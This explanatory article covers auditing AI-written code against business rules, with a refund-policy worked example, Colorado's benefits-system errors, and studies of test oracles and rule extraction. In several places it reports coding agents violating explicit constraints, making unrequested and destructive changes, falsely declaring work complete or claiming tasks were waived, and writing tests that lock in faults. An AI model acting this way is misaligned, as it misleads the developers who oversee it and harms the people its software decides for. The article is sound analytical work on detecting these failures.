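# Auditing AI-written software against the business rules it should encode

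## Business rules, intent and what a passing test shows

Organisations make many decisions through software. A program may calculate the refund when a customer returns a pair of shoes, or determine whether a family qualifies for help with food or medical bills. Software engineers call the rules behind such decisions business rules, even when the organisation is a government agency. People used to write all the programs that apply these rules, but large language models, AI systems that turn instructions in ordinary language into text or code, now write many of them. Whether a person or a model wrote it, a program can look sensible when read, run without errors and pass its tests while applying a different rule from the one the organisation intended. Auditing a program against its business rules means looking for such differences.

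### What a business rule is

For an auditor's purposes, a business rule is a statement of what an organisation's software must decide or do in given circumstances, such as when a refund is due. Older definitions are broader. *Defining Business Rules* (Hay and Healy, 2000), the final report of an industry working group, includes any statement that "defines or constrains some aspect of the business", such as a restriction on smoking or a definition of the word "customer". A later industry standard, Semantics of Business Vocabulary and Business Rules (SBVR), limits business rules to those "under business jurisdiction". BRCommunity's *SBVR Speaks* explains that the business must be able to enact, revise and discontinue such rules as it sees fit, which excludes the law of gravity.

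Jurisdiction matters because a person or body, called the rule owner, has to settle what a rule means when its wording does not. A shop owns its refund terms more or less outright, but legislators wrote most of a welfare agency's eligibility rules, and the agency's programmers have no authority to change them.

Some rules cannot be written into a program. SBVR's example is a car-rental firm's rule that staff must not hand a car to a customer who appears drunk or drugged, which a clerk can apply but a computer system cannot. Rules that can be programmed still need translating, because most code consists of steps and a business rule, as Hay and Healy point out, is declarative. It describes a state of affairs that the business requires, suggests or forbids, without giving the steps for reaching it.

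### From intent to decision

A business rule starts with the rule owner's intent, which is what they want the software to do, including anything the written rule leaves out. Someone writes a policy to express that intent. An analyst or a model turns the policy into a specification, which describes explicitly, in prose or formal language, what the program should do. A programmer or a model turns the specification into code, which takes the facts of a case and produces a decision. A specification or code is faithful if it agrees with the rule owner's intent in every case the rule covers.

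Hay and Healy trace a rule of an imaginary car-rental company, EU-Rent, through most of these steps. The policy reads, "We only rent cars in legal, roadworthy condition to our customers." It leads to working instructions, including a list of conditions that call for a service or repair, such as more than 5,000 miles since the last service, unsatisfactory brakes and significant fluid leaks. The analyst then splits the list into atomic rules, which can't be broken down further without losing information. One requires the company to schedule a service for any car that has gone more than 5,000 miles since its last one. The formal version tests whether `Car.miles-current-period > 5000` and, if so, calls `Schedule-service`.

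Each line appears to restate the one before, but each has lost something. "Roadworthy" has become a list, and a car can be unfit for the road in ways the list omits. The atomic rule books a service but, taken alone, doesn't keep the car off the road until the service happens, which was the point of the policy. The formal version counts miles in the "current period", which works if the period begins at the last service. If a programmer instead resets the counter every January, a lightly used car could go for years without a service. Even a program that follows the policy faithfully will make the wrong decision if a clerk mistypes the mileage.

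Rewording alone can also make a rule ambiguous. Hay and Healy note that saying a customer requests a car model "on a date" leaves open whether the date is when the customer makes the request or when they need the car. There isn't always a good original text to check, either. Many rules grow out of daily operations and are never set out in a formal policy, so analysts often start from what Hay and Healy call "business ramblings", which run several ideas together and are sometimes ambiguous, perhaps on purpose.

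Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both programs run, and both fit the request. Lahiri argues that a human developer would choose between them by using knowledge of the field or asking the user, while a model would rely on patterns in its training data. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since human developers also guess. He is more convincing when he argues that models produce code faster than people can review it, and that the code is plausible enough to make its errors hard to spot.

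A more precise specification narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the specification may itself be wrong. Researchers can measure whether a specification is too strict or too loose, but only against examples of correct answers. According to Lahiri, only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct. For a business rule, that means the rule owner.

### Colorado's benefits system

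Human programmers encoded rules incorrectly on a large scale well before AI models wrote code. In September 2004, Colorado launched a system to determine who could receive Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes), food stamps and other welfare benefits. State programmers translated the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied the tables to each case. *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article by Danielle Citron, reports that the programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system by April 2007.

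Many of these rules withheld benefits that the law granted. The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, although Colorado law disqualifies a person with a drug conviction only if the court found misuse of food stamps. Other errors granted benefits wrongly, such as giving food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

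The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Wrong rules do not explain all of these errors, since a decision can also be based on wrong facts, and Citron notes that the people affected could not easily tell which had caused theirs. The state repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture in 2008 over errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

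Eligibility workers reviewed the computer's decisions before issuing them, but Citron says they failed to catch its errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. EDS did not test the system for mistakes in the policy it contained, and Colorado piloted it for only twenty days in a few counties before using it statewide. A Denver newspaper reported the cancer patients' problem in May 2005, but the error was not corrected until March 2007. In the meantime, workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors. Citron counted wrong rules from the notes that accompanied corrections to the tables, so her count presumably misses any that nobody noticed. She suspects that the bad rules would have stayed hidden if the system had failed less spectacularly.

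Citron says the rules went wrong because programmers lacked policy knowledge and preferred yes-or-no questions, which are easy to code. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer may be tempted to code only the three-month limit. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), looking back on such systems, attributes the erroneous rules more often to mistake or inattention than to malice.

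Adding an expert to the team may not be enough to make software follow the rules it should encode. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked fifteen small teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy statute into a tool that tells a layperson how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Even with a legal expert on the team, the tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice and presented the law as stricter than it is. The participants did not recognise the errors. They were students, so the study is a poor guide to how often experienced professionals fail, but it is a good reason not to take a developer's confidence as evidence that code follows the rules.

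### Where a test gets its authority

Developers usually look for errors by testing. A test feeds an input to the program and checks whether the output is correct. The test oracle is whatever makes that judgment. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function called `isLeapYear`, which returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, such as the rule that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem.

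Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote an oracle, acted as one or otherwise helped determine it. They sorted the studies by the source of authority a person would cite to defend the verdict, and distinguished seven sources.

| Source of authority | What the verdict appeals to | For the year 1900 | Studies with this as main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | A description of intended behaviour, in formal or ordinary language | The written calendar rule | 35 |
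| Implementation-derived | The current code or its existing tests | Whatever the function returns today | 17 |
| Model-parametric | What the model learned in training, with no outside reference | The model's own belief about 1900 | 17 |
| Human-elicited | Criteria that a person supplies for this judgement | A reviewer's ruling | 7 |
| Reference-differential | A separate implementation | Another calendar program's answer | 5 |
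| Regression-from-prior-version | An earlier version of the program | The previous release's answer | 2 |
| Implicit-intrinsic | General signs of failure, such as a crash or malformed output | Only that the function returns true or false | 0 |

The source a check relies on is separate from the method of checking. "LLM-as-a-judge", a common label for asking a model whether an output is right, names only the method. The judging model may be relying on a specification or on its own general knowledge. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust the verdict. Their claim is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates by source. They also accept that a defective specification can be worth less than a well-checked second implementation.

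The seven bases for a verdict vary greatly in how useful they are for checking business rules. A written rule, or a ruling from someone with authority over it, connects the verdict directly to the rule owner. An earlier version or a second program does so only indirectly, and only if someone once checked it against the rule. When the same model writes several programs and takes their agreement as the right answer, the programs may all share one misreading. General knowledge works well for public rules such as those for leap years, but badly for one shop's refund terms, which the model has probably never seen. Just over half of the 83 studies reached their verdicts without a specification.

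### Why a test taken from the code cannot expose a misreading

Suppose a programmer forgets the exception for century years, so `isLeapYear` returns `true` for every year divisible by 4. A tool that derives tests from the code runs the function on 1900, gets `true`, and writes a test that expects `true`, which passes. The tool could do the same for every year from 1 to 3000, exercise every line of the function, and report 3,000 passes.

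Let *I*(*x*) be the answer the rule owner intends for case *x*, and *P*(*x*) the answer the program gives. The auditor wants to know whether *P*(*x*) = *I*(*x*). The code-derived test records *e* = *P*(*x*) and then checks whether *P*(*x*) = *e*. Because the test never uses *I*(*x*), any program that behaves the same way twice will pass, whatever rule it applies. A pass is therefore equally likely whether or not the program applies the intended rule, so it is no evidence either way.

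Such tests are useful for catching later changes. If a new version *P*′ gives a different answer from *P*, the test fails and somebody investigates. But if the answer changed because a developer corrected the rule, the test fails on the right answer, and the developer has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source libraries, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. Depending on the library, between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8%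 revealed it. In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that expected the error.

Even the small share of tests that revealed faults is higher than normal practice would give, because test-writing tools commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code. This discards the tests that expose a fault, which Charoosaei and colleagues kept to count them. The study used artificial faults, scientific libraries and a small model, so the percentages may not carry over to a stronger model working on refunds. The argument from *P* and *I* does not depend on the model. The tests that did reveal faults presumably drew on something besides the faulty behaviour, such as the older code, function names or the model's knowledge of the library.

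A test's expected results can come from the business rule instead of the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models plain-language requirements based on ten real bugs in a Java library, without the code. The expected results they wrote matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program under test. Accuracy varied considerably between models and between bugs, and ten bugs is a small sample.

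A test of this kind can fail when the code is based on a misreading of the rule, so a pass is some evidence that the code follows the rule. The strength of that evidence depends on who interpreted the rule. Suppose a model is asked to "remove duplicates" from a list in which 2 is repeated. If it takes this to mean "keep one copy of each", it will write both the program and the test to produce 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted 1, 3, 4 will still see the test pass. The test is based on the written request, as it should be, but it relies on the same interpretation as the program, and the rule owner hasn't confirmed that interpretation.

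### A refund policy for the worked examples

An invented online shop supplies the worked examples from here on. The shop's management is the rule owner, and its written refund policy consists of four rules:

- R1. An item returned within 30 days is refunded at the price paid.
- R2. From day 31 to day 60 the customer gets 80% of the price as store credit.
- R3. Sale items cannot be returned unless faulty.
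- R4. Shipping costs $8 and is free on orders of $100 or more, and if returns bring such an order below $100, the $8 is deducted from the refund.

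## How AI-written code departs from the intended rule

Suppose the shop gives its four refund rules to a model and gets back the Python function below. The function takes an item and a number of days, and returns an amount and the form in which the customer receives it.

```python
def refund(item, days):
    if item.on_sale:
        return 0, None
    if days < 30:
        return item.price_paid, "money"
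    if days <= 60:
        return 0.80 * item.price_paid, "store credit"
    return 0, None
```

The function runs, and it handles the most common returns correctly. A customer who brings back a $50 pair of shoes after a week receives $50, and one who waits six weeks receives $40 in store credit. But it departs from the policy in three places, and elsewhere it implements specific answers to questions the policy leaves open. Models can also make mistakes that a reviewer can't find by reading the finished function, such as changing things they were told to leave alone.

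### Six departures to look for

The function omits R4, the shipping rule. Suppose a customer orders two $60 jackets, pays no shipping because the order comes to $120, and returns one within the month. The order is now worth $60, so the shop should deduct $8 and refund $52, but the function refunds $60. The function receives a single item and R4 depends on the whole order, so adding a line would not fix it. An omitted rule is hard to notice when reading code because every line present may be correct. An auditor therefore has to start from the policy and look for the code that applies each rule.

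Finding a rule mentioned in the code does not show that the code applies it. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had a model rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Its version of `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, recognised and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. A refund program could similarly load a setting called `free_shipping_minimum` and never use it.

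Sometimes AI-written code departs from the intended rule because the request never stated it. Wang (2026), in *VibeContract*, asked GPT-5.2 Instant to "Build an ATM Java project for me" and received code for a bank account that accepts a negative opening balance. Wang treats this as a logic flaw, which it would be for most banks, but a bank moving overdrawn accounts from an older system would need negative balances. The request did not specify which bank the code was for, and only the rule owner can say whether an unstated rule is missing.

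A wrong boundary is easier to see in the code if the reader knows to look for it. R2 starts on day 31, so R1 covers day 30, but `days < 30` stops at day 29. The customer who returns the $50 shoes on day 30 gets $40 in store credit instead of $50. Tests on day 10 and day 45 would both pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an AI-written fix to a machine-learning library that also worked for only part of a range. One setting should have accepted any fraction between 0 and 1, but some fractions still caused an error after the fix.

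R3 forbids the return of sale items unless they are faulty, but the function omits the exception. It refuses every sale item, including a pair of boots whose sole came off on the first day. AI-written code can also make an exception too broad. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates, and a bug made it reject ordinary points too when a setting called `evaluate` was off. Wang and colleagues show an AI-written fix that skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false alarms but also let imaginary coordinates through.

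Models sometimes remove an exception that the code already handled correctly. In the text-search program `grep`, a negative limit on the number of matching lines means no limit, according to the manual. When Shafique and colleagues had a model audit the new version of `grep`, it concluded that the program should reject negative limits, and the agent writing the code made the change. The next audit checked the manual again and reversed the change.

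When a model chooses a plausible reading that the owner did not mean, every line of the code may look correct. R1 sets a limit of "within 30 days" but doesn't specify when the count starts. If the program counts from the order date and management meant the delivery date, a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive loses a week. The model may never have detected the ambiguity. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands itself, whether they could "paginate" a page of memes. The agent made the page load more memes as the user scrolled. The developer, who had apparently expected page numbers or a "next" button, asked how to get to the next page.

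A model can also ignore an explicit constraint. Suppose management raises the store credit in R2 from 80% to 85% and tells the model to change nothing else, but the model also tidies up the code that counts days. Anyone who checks only the new percentage will miss the second change. In one of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer wanted a minimal change that would let one database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. To catch unauthorized changes, an auditor has to compare everything the model changed with what it had permission to change.

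The last departure is a false report that the work is done. A developer in another session asked an agent to recheck a task item by item, and the agent answered that all ten items were complete. The feature then failed when the developer tried it, because the database lacked a column it needed. Shafique and colleagues found agents declaring partly written features complete and skipping others on the grounds that someone had waived them, when nobody had. A false report doesn't change what a customer receives, but it can lead an auditor to believe that R4 is in the code when it isn't.

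Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) puts these departures in a single category, "Business Logic Mismatch", one of nine that cover hundreds of failures in more than 15 AI-built applications. A finer division is more useful for an audit, because a search that finds omitted rules won't necessarily find wrong boundaries.

### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

The largest body of evidence on how often these departures happen comes from developers' objections. Tang and colleagues collected the logs of 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They had a model, GPT-5.4, read each session and pick out episodes in which the coding agent failed to do what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer then corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded episodes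 that the conversation did not support, which cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

The model then labelled each episode by what had gone wrong. Some episodes received more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated a developer's constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
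| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a technical problem | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% |

These percentages are shares of the episodes in which something visibly went wrong, so they do not mean that agents break constraints in 38% of tasks or that 38% of AI-written code breaks a rule. Some of the constraints were about how the agent worked, such as an instruction to stop asking for confirmation, and did not affect what the finished program would decide. Some constraints were also implicit. In one of these episodes, an agent setting up passwordless login changed a user database in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. According to the researchers' description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible.

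The model also labelled causes, though less reliably, matching the experts' answers 72% of the time. In 44% of the episodes of misread intent, the developer's request had an important gap. In nearly three-quarters of the constraint violations, the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction. If those labels are roughly right, clarifying a refund policy would prevent some misreadings but would not make an agent follow the parts that were already clear.

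The method cannot detect a departure that the developer never noticed or fixed by hand without comment. This is a serious gap for business rules, because a developer sees at once that an agent has asked for confirmation again but may never try a return on day 30. That mistake surfaces when a customer complains, perhaps months after the session, and is never counted. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their logs capture constraint violations more completely than small coding errors. Wrong boundaries and lost exceptions would mostly fall under faulty code, so the 17.82% figure probably understates them. The logs also come from developers who chose to publish them, and underrepresent work inside organisations, which build most refund and benefits systems.

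Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those that remained. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward code that passes its tests, while obedience to constraints and honest reporting are harder to measure. They also found that in 91.49% of cases where the log showed a problem being resolved, the developer had to object first. This figure overstates how often agents need correction, because the method counts only mistakes developers objected to and so leaves out most of those that agents caught themselves.

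### Patches that pass their tests

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, usually judge code by tests instead of developers' reactions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which a model must fix by changing the code. The benchmark accepts a change, or patch, if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix. The expected results in these tests don't come from the model's code, but the tests can still leave cases out.

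Wang and colleagues examined 877 accepted patches from three AI tools. Running the projects' other tests as well showed that 68 of them were wrong. To find subtler differences, the researchers gave a model the AI patch and the developers' fix and asked it to write a test that one would pass and the other would fail. The model managed this for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

A difference is not necessarily an error. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did when it let imaginary coordinates through. Another 6 solved it only for some inputs. By extrapolation, they estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong.

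The 51 undecided patches show how hard it is to settle what a program should do when no rule owner is available to ask. The researchers had the problem report, the code, the tests and the developers' fix, yet in two-thirds of cases they could not tell whether a different behaviour was acceptable. The developers' fix is also an imperfect stand-in for intent. In one case, a SymPy function writes out Python tuples, which are sequences of values in parentheses. The developers' version always puts a comma before the closing parenthesis, while the AI's leaves it out if the tuple is empty. Python does not accept `(,)`, so the AI's version is probably better, although it counts as a divergence.

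In 36 of the 77 cases, the AI and the developers had changed the same behaviour in different ways. In 21, the AI had changed something that the developers left alone, and in only 4 had it left out a change that they made. An auditor who looks only for omissions would miss many of these differences. Many of the additions dealt with situations that the developers' fix did not address. The last line of the refund function is a similar addition. It refuses returns after day 60, which is a sensible guess, but the shop's policy doesn't cover that period and nobody at the shop decided the rule.

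The study appeared in 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, but Wang and colleagues first published it in March 2025, and the tools they tested are older still. Current agents probably produce fewer wrong patches, but a better agent doesn't make a thin set of tests more thorough.

### Whole applications and acceptable changes

A model that writes an entire application has little to go on except the written requirements, whereas a model that patches a program can often infer its purpose from the rest of the code. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) gave models plain-language requirements for web applications without saying how to build them. An automated evaluator then used each application through a browser, and it agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, produced a fully correct result on the first try 46%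 and 42% of the time. Seven of the nine models did worse when adding features to their own code than to a stable reference version, so early mistakes tended to compound.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ViBench's failure analysis, a substantial proportion of the failures came from requirements that the model had omitted or misunderstood rather than from mistakes in carrying them out, though it gives no percentage. In one ViBench application, for example, a request to follow another user could stay pending after that user's account became public, although the requirements said that following a public account takes effect immediately.

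Scores have risen a great deal since then. According to Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check*, by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the benchmark's tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. Vaezipoor's employer has invested in Replit, the coding company that helped create the benchmark. The newer figures cover only applications built from scratch, whereas the earlier ones also include features added to existing applications, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. But building from scratch was the harder task in the original study, which suggests that the improvement is real.

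A pass still shows only that the application does what the test plan checks. People write ViBench's plans, and the refund function would pass a plan that tested only the return of one pair of shoes in the first week and another in the sixth. Researchers who check applications by hand against expectations they wrote beforehand keep finding failures. *FlowCheck* (2026), for example, records 23 in applications from three AI systems.

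Maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, apply a broader standard than any test plan. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding tools, released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would accept them into the project. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The shortfall does not measure how often models misread rules, because a maintainer may reject a correct change that is hard to maintain, or accept one that misapplies a rule they did not think to check.

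In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), Georgetown University researchers tested 2024 models on the public benefits rules for Medicaid and SNAP (food stamps). The models were better at turning policy into code when the prompt was detailed and the policy's logic was simple, and the researchers concluded that people had to review the output. Models have changed too much since then for the results to show how often a current one would get an eligibility rule wrong, but the finding about simple logic fits what happened in Colorado, where programmers had to encode exceptions that referred to other exceptions.

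### Programs that rarely crash

AI-written code did better than human-written code on one measure of quality, failures on random input, in a recent study by Shafique and colleagues. Agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new versions of ten Linux programs from the manuals, without access to the existing programs or their code. The programs included a command shell, a file-transfer program and `make`, which builds software from its source files. The researchers then fed both versions large amounts of random input (fuzz testing) and found 19 distinct failures in the human-written versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. No AI-written program had more failures than its human-written counterpart, and three of the five AI failures originated in older libraries that both versions used.

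In this kind of test, a program fails only if it crashes or hangs. Fuzz testing checks whether *P*(*x*) arrives at all, and never compares it with *I*(*x*), the answer the rule owner intends. The following refund function would survive any amount of random input:

```python
def refund(item, days):
    return 0, None
```

The program is perfectly reliable in the Linux study's sense, yet it denies every customer a refund. Another program could apply all four refund rules correctly and still crash whenever a clerk types a letter into the date field.

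Crashes are also easier for a model to eliminate than misreadings. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so an agent can look for crashes without asking anyone what the program is for. The agents in the Linux study audited the finished code for security flaws, repaired it and audited it again, fourteen times in the case of `make`, using standard tools that detect memory errors. Such tools don't detect that a program refunds $40 when it should refund $50.

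The AI-written programs were robust partly because they did less. The human-written file-transfer program can crash on certain characters outside the basic English set because of a fault in a shared library. The AI-written version avoids the crash because it never turns on support for such characters, but it silently discards them when a user types them. The manual doesn't specify how the program should treat these characters, so discarding them breaks no written rule, though a user with an accented letter in a file name would probably consider it a bug.

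Making the same programs do what their manuals describe took much more work, even though the models may have learned something about them in training. The agents had based their tests on the manuals, but some tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option did anything. The eleven unused options in `less` remained after four rounds of auditing, with 1,217 of 1,221 tests passing. The new `make` passed all the agents' tests and more than twenty audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. Shafique and colleagues found this by trying to build real software with it, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. Adding the missing features and fixing the incomplete ones took about another week.

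## Collecting the rules from documents, code and people

An audit needs a list of rules that does not depend on the program being audited. The shop's four rules fit on one page, but most organisations keep theirs in several places, including policy documents, comments in code, old programs and the memories of staff. An auditor starts with the written policy, searches the other sources for rules it leaves out, and notes where each rule came from. The rule owner then confirms, corrects or rejects each entry. Extracting rules from documents, code, program runs or conversations is called specification mining, and models now do much of it.

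### What a rule entry contains

An entry for R3, the rule on sale items, could look like this:

| Field | Entry for R3 |
|---|---|
| Source | Written refund policy, third rule |
| Owner | The shop's management |
| Condition | The customer bought the item on sale |
| Exception | The item is faulty |
| Effective dates | None given, so management must supply them |
| Signs of a breach | A refund for a sale item with no recorded fault, or a refusal of one with a recorded fault |
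| Status | Waiting for management to confirm |

The source lets anyone check the entry against the original wording. Dates matter because rules change. If management raises the store credit in R2 from 80% to 85% in March, an auditor checking a February return needs the 80% figure. To list the signs of a breach, the auditor has to check that the shop's records could reveal one. If clerks never record faults, nobody can tell from the records whether the program applied R3 correctly.

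The auditor then restates the rule in Given-When-Then form, a template from software testing that separates the circumstances, the event and the required outcome. R3 needs two statements:

- Given that a customer bought an item on sale and it is not faulty, when the customer asks to return it, then the shop refuses.
- Given that a customer bought an item on sale and it is faulty, when the customer asks to return it, then the shop accepts the return.

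The refund function in the previous section satisfies the first statement and breaks the second, so a test of R3 that used only an ordinary sale item would have missed the error. The second statement gives no amount because R3 only lifts the ban. R1 and R2 presumably set the amount, but management should confirm that.

Splitting a rule is harder when it lists alternatives. In *AGENTEST*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules for testing AI customer-service agents. One airline rule allows a customer to cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. To test whether the agent refuses when it should, a tester has to make all four conditions false at once. If the tester changes only the booking time and the booking is in business class, the customer is still allowed to cancel, so the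 test doesn't check for a refusal.

### Extracting rules from policy text

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns policy documents into structured rules. It first splits each document into passages. Paragraphs worked best, because single sentences lost the qualifiers around them and overlapping passages produced duplicate rules. An optional filter keeps passages that show signs of a rule, such as an obligation, an exception or a deadline. A model then fills in fixed fields for each rule, including whom it applies to, its conditions and exceptions, what it requires and where it came from. Further model calls check for missing or conflicting fields and repair them. Finally, the pipeline merges duplicates and marks which rules can be tested.

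The researchers ran the pipeline on part of the EU's AI Act, the US health privacy rule and two sets of AI guidelines. It found 55% of the AI Act passages in which human annotators had identified rules, and 71% to 76% of those in the other documents. In a separate comparison of settings, GPT-5-mini reached 94%, but this fell to 89% after the software merged duplicates, so merging probably removes some distinct rules. The share of extracted rules that the pipeline marked as testable ranged from 33% for the AI Act to 86% for the health privacy rule.

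Legal texts also contain rules that depend on each other. Maryland's data breach law lets a company delay telling people about a breach if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede a criminal investigation. A later paragraph requires the notice as soon as reasonably practicable once the agency determines that it would no longer impede the investigation. Anyone who extracts only the later paragraph misses the delay it refers to. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had a model encode the breach laws of 13 US states as Python objects with explicit links between rules. The results passed 89.4% of tests of whether the model had recorded details such as conditions and references correctly, which is easier than deciding a case correctly.

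AgenTest, Quan and colleagues' system, checks for missed rules by tracking which passages support at least one rule and having a model reread the rest. An auditor can do the same by hand, highlighting each passage that supports a rule and rereading the unmarked ones.

Rereading can't recover a rule that nobody wrote down. Quan and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that adds a bag to Bob's reservation at Alice's request and charges Bob's card. Neither the agent's instructions nor the descriptions of its tools stated that only the owner of a reservation may change it. AgenTest therefore also uses a model to suggest unstated rules from its general knowledge. In tests of agents running on two models, such rules made up 45 of the 89 broken rules on one and 44 of the 121 on the other.

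The suggestions are less reliable than rules taken from text. Human annotators judged 88% of AgenTest's 551 rules correct, with 91% correct among those from the agents' instructions but only 81% among those from general knowledge. Of the 66 incorrect rules, 30 had no support in any source (one banned post-office-box addresses), 19 contradicted a source and 17 had lost a condition. For the refund policy, a model would probably suggest that customers need a receipt and that shoes must be unworn. Many shops have such rules, but this shop's policy contains neither, so the auditor should ask management whether they apply.

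### Recovering rules from coding conversations

The conversation in which someone asks a model to write a program may contain rules that appear nowhere else. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) recovers specifications from such conversations at Meta. A model reads the conversation and the resulting code, then writes the purpose, the essential design decisions, the facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the code, and a list of requirements. A second agent, which sees neither the conversation nor the new code, rebuilds the software from this specification.

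AfterVibe scores the rebuilt version out of 6. It gives up to 3 points for passing tests taken from the conversation, up to 2 for meeting a separate list of requirements, and 1 if a model judges that the version as a whole matches the original intent. The average score across 72 projects was 5.06, which rose to 5.74 after a model revised the specifications.

Rebuilding is a good way to find omissions. In one example, a developer's summary of a change omitted the requirement to count failed reads separately from failed deletions. The version rebuilt from that summary mixed up the two, among other faults, and scored 0.5, while the one rebuilt from AfterVibe's specification scored 6.

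A high score doesn't show that the specification matches what anyone intended, because AfterVibe treats whatever the developer accepted as what they wanted. Suppose a manager at the shop had accepted `days < 30` without noticing the error. The recovered specification might then require a full refund "in fewer than 30 days", and the second agent would rebuild the same mistake and score well. An auditor who uses conversations should therefore record whether a person stated each rule or just didn't object to it.

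### Writing postconditions from comments

Programmers often describe what a function should do in a comment above it. A model can turn the comment into a postcondition, a formal condition that the function's result must satisfy. For the refund function, one postcondition is `0 <= amount <= item.price_paid`. The computer can check it every time the function runs.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tried this on Defects4J, a collection of real past bugs in Java projects. They gave two models the comments on functions that contained bugs, with and without the faulty code, and asked for ten postconditions each time. A postcondition caught a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the version the developers had fixed. Together, the models caught 64 of 525 bugs (about 12%). One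 of these bugs was in a text-wrapping function whose comment specified a maximum line width. GPT-4 used the comment to write a check that no line exceeded that width, which the faulty function failed.

Newer models catch more bugs. Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) report in *SpecProbe* that GPT-5.5 caught 233 of 726 Defects4J bugs, or 32%. The method has also improved. SpecProbe lets a postcondition compare values from before and after a function runs, and with GPT-4o it caught 88 bugs, while a reconstruction of the earlier method caught 57. Some of GPT-5.5's success may come from having seen these old, public bugs in training. It caught only 4 of 29 bugs from more recent fixes, although that sample is too small to show much.

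An auditor would find these postconditions harder to use than a reader might expect from the counts, because the researchers had the fixed code and could discard any postcondition that failed on it. An auditor has only the code under audit. Zhang and colleagues also wrote postconditions for 500 randomly chosen functions that the bug fixes had not touched, and 94 of them failed. A failure shows that the comment, the postcondition and the code do not all agree, but someone still has to work out which is wrong.

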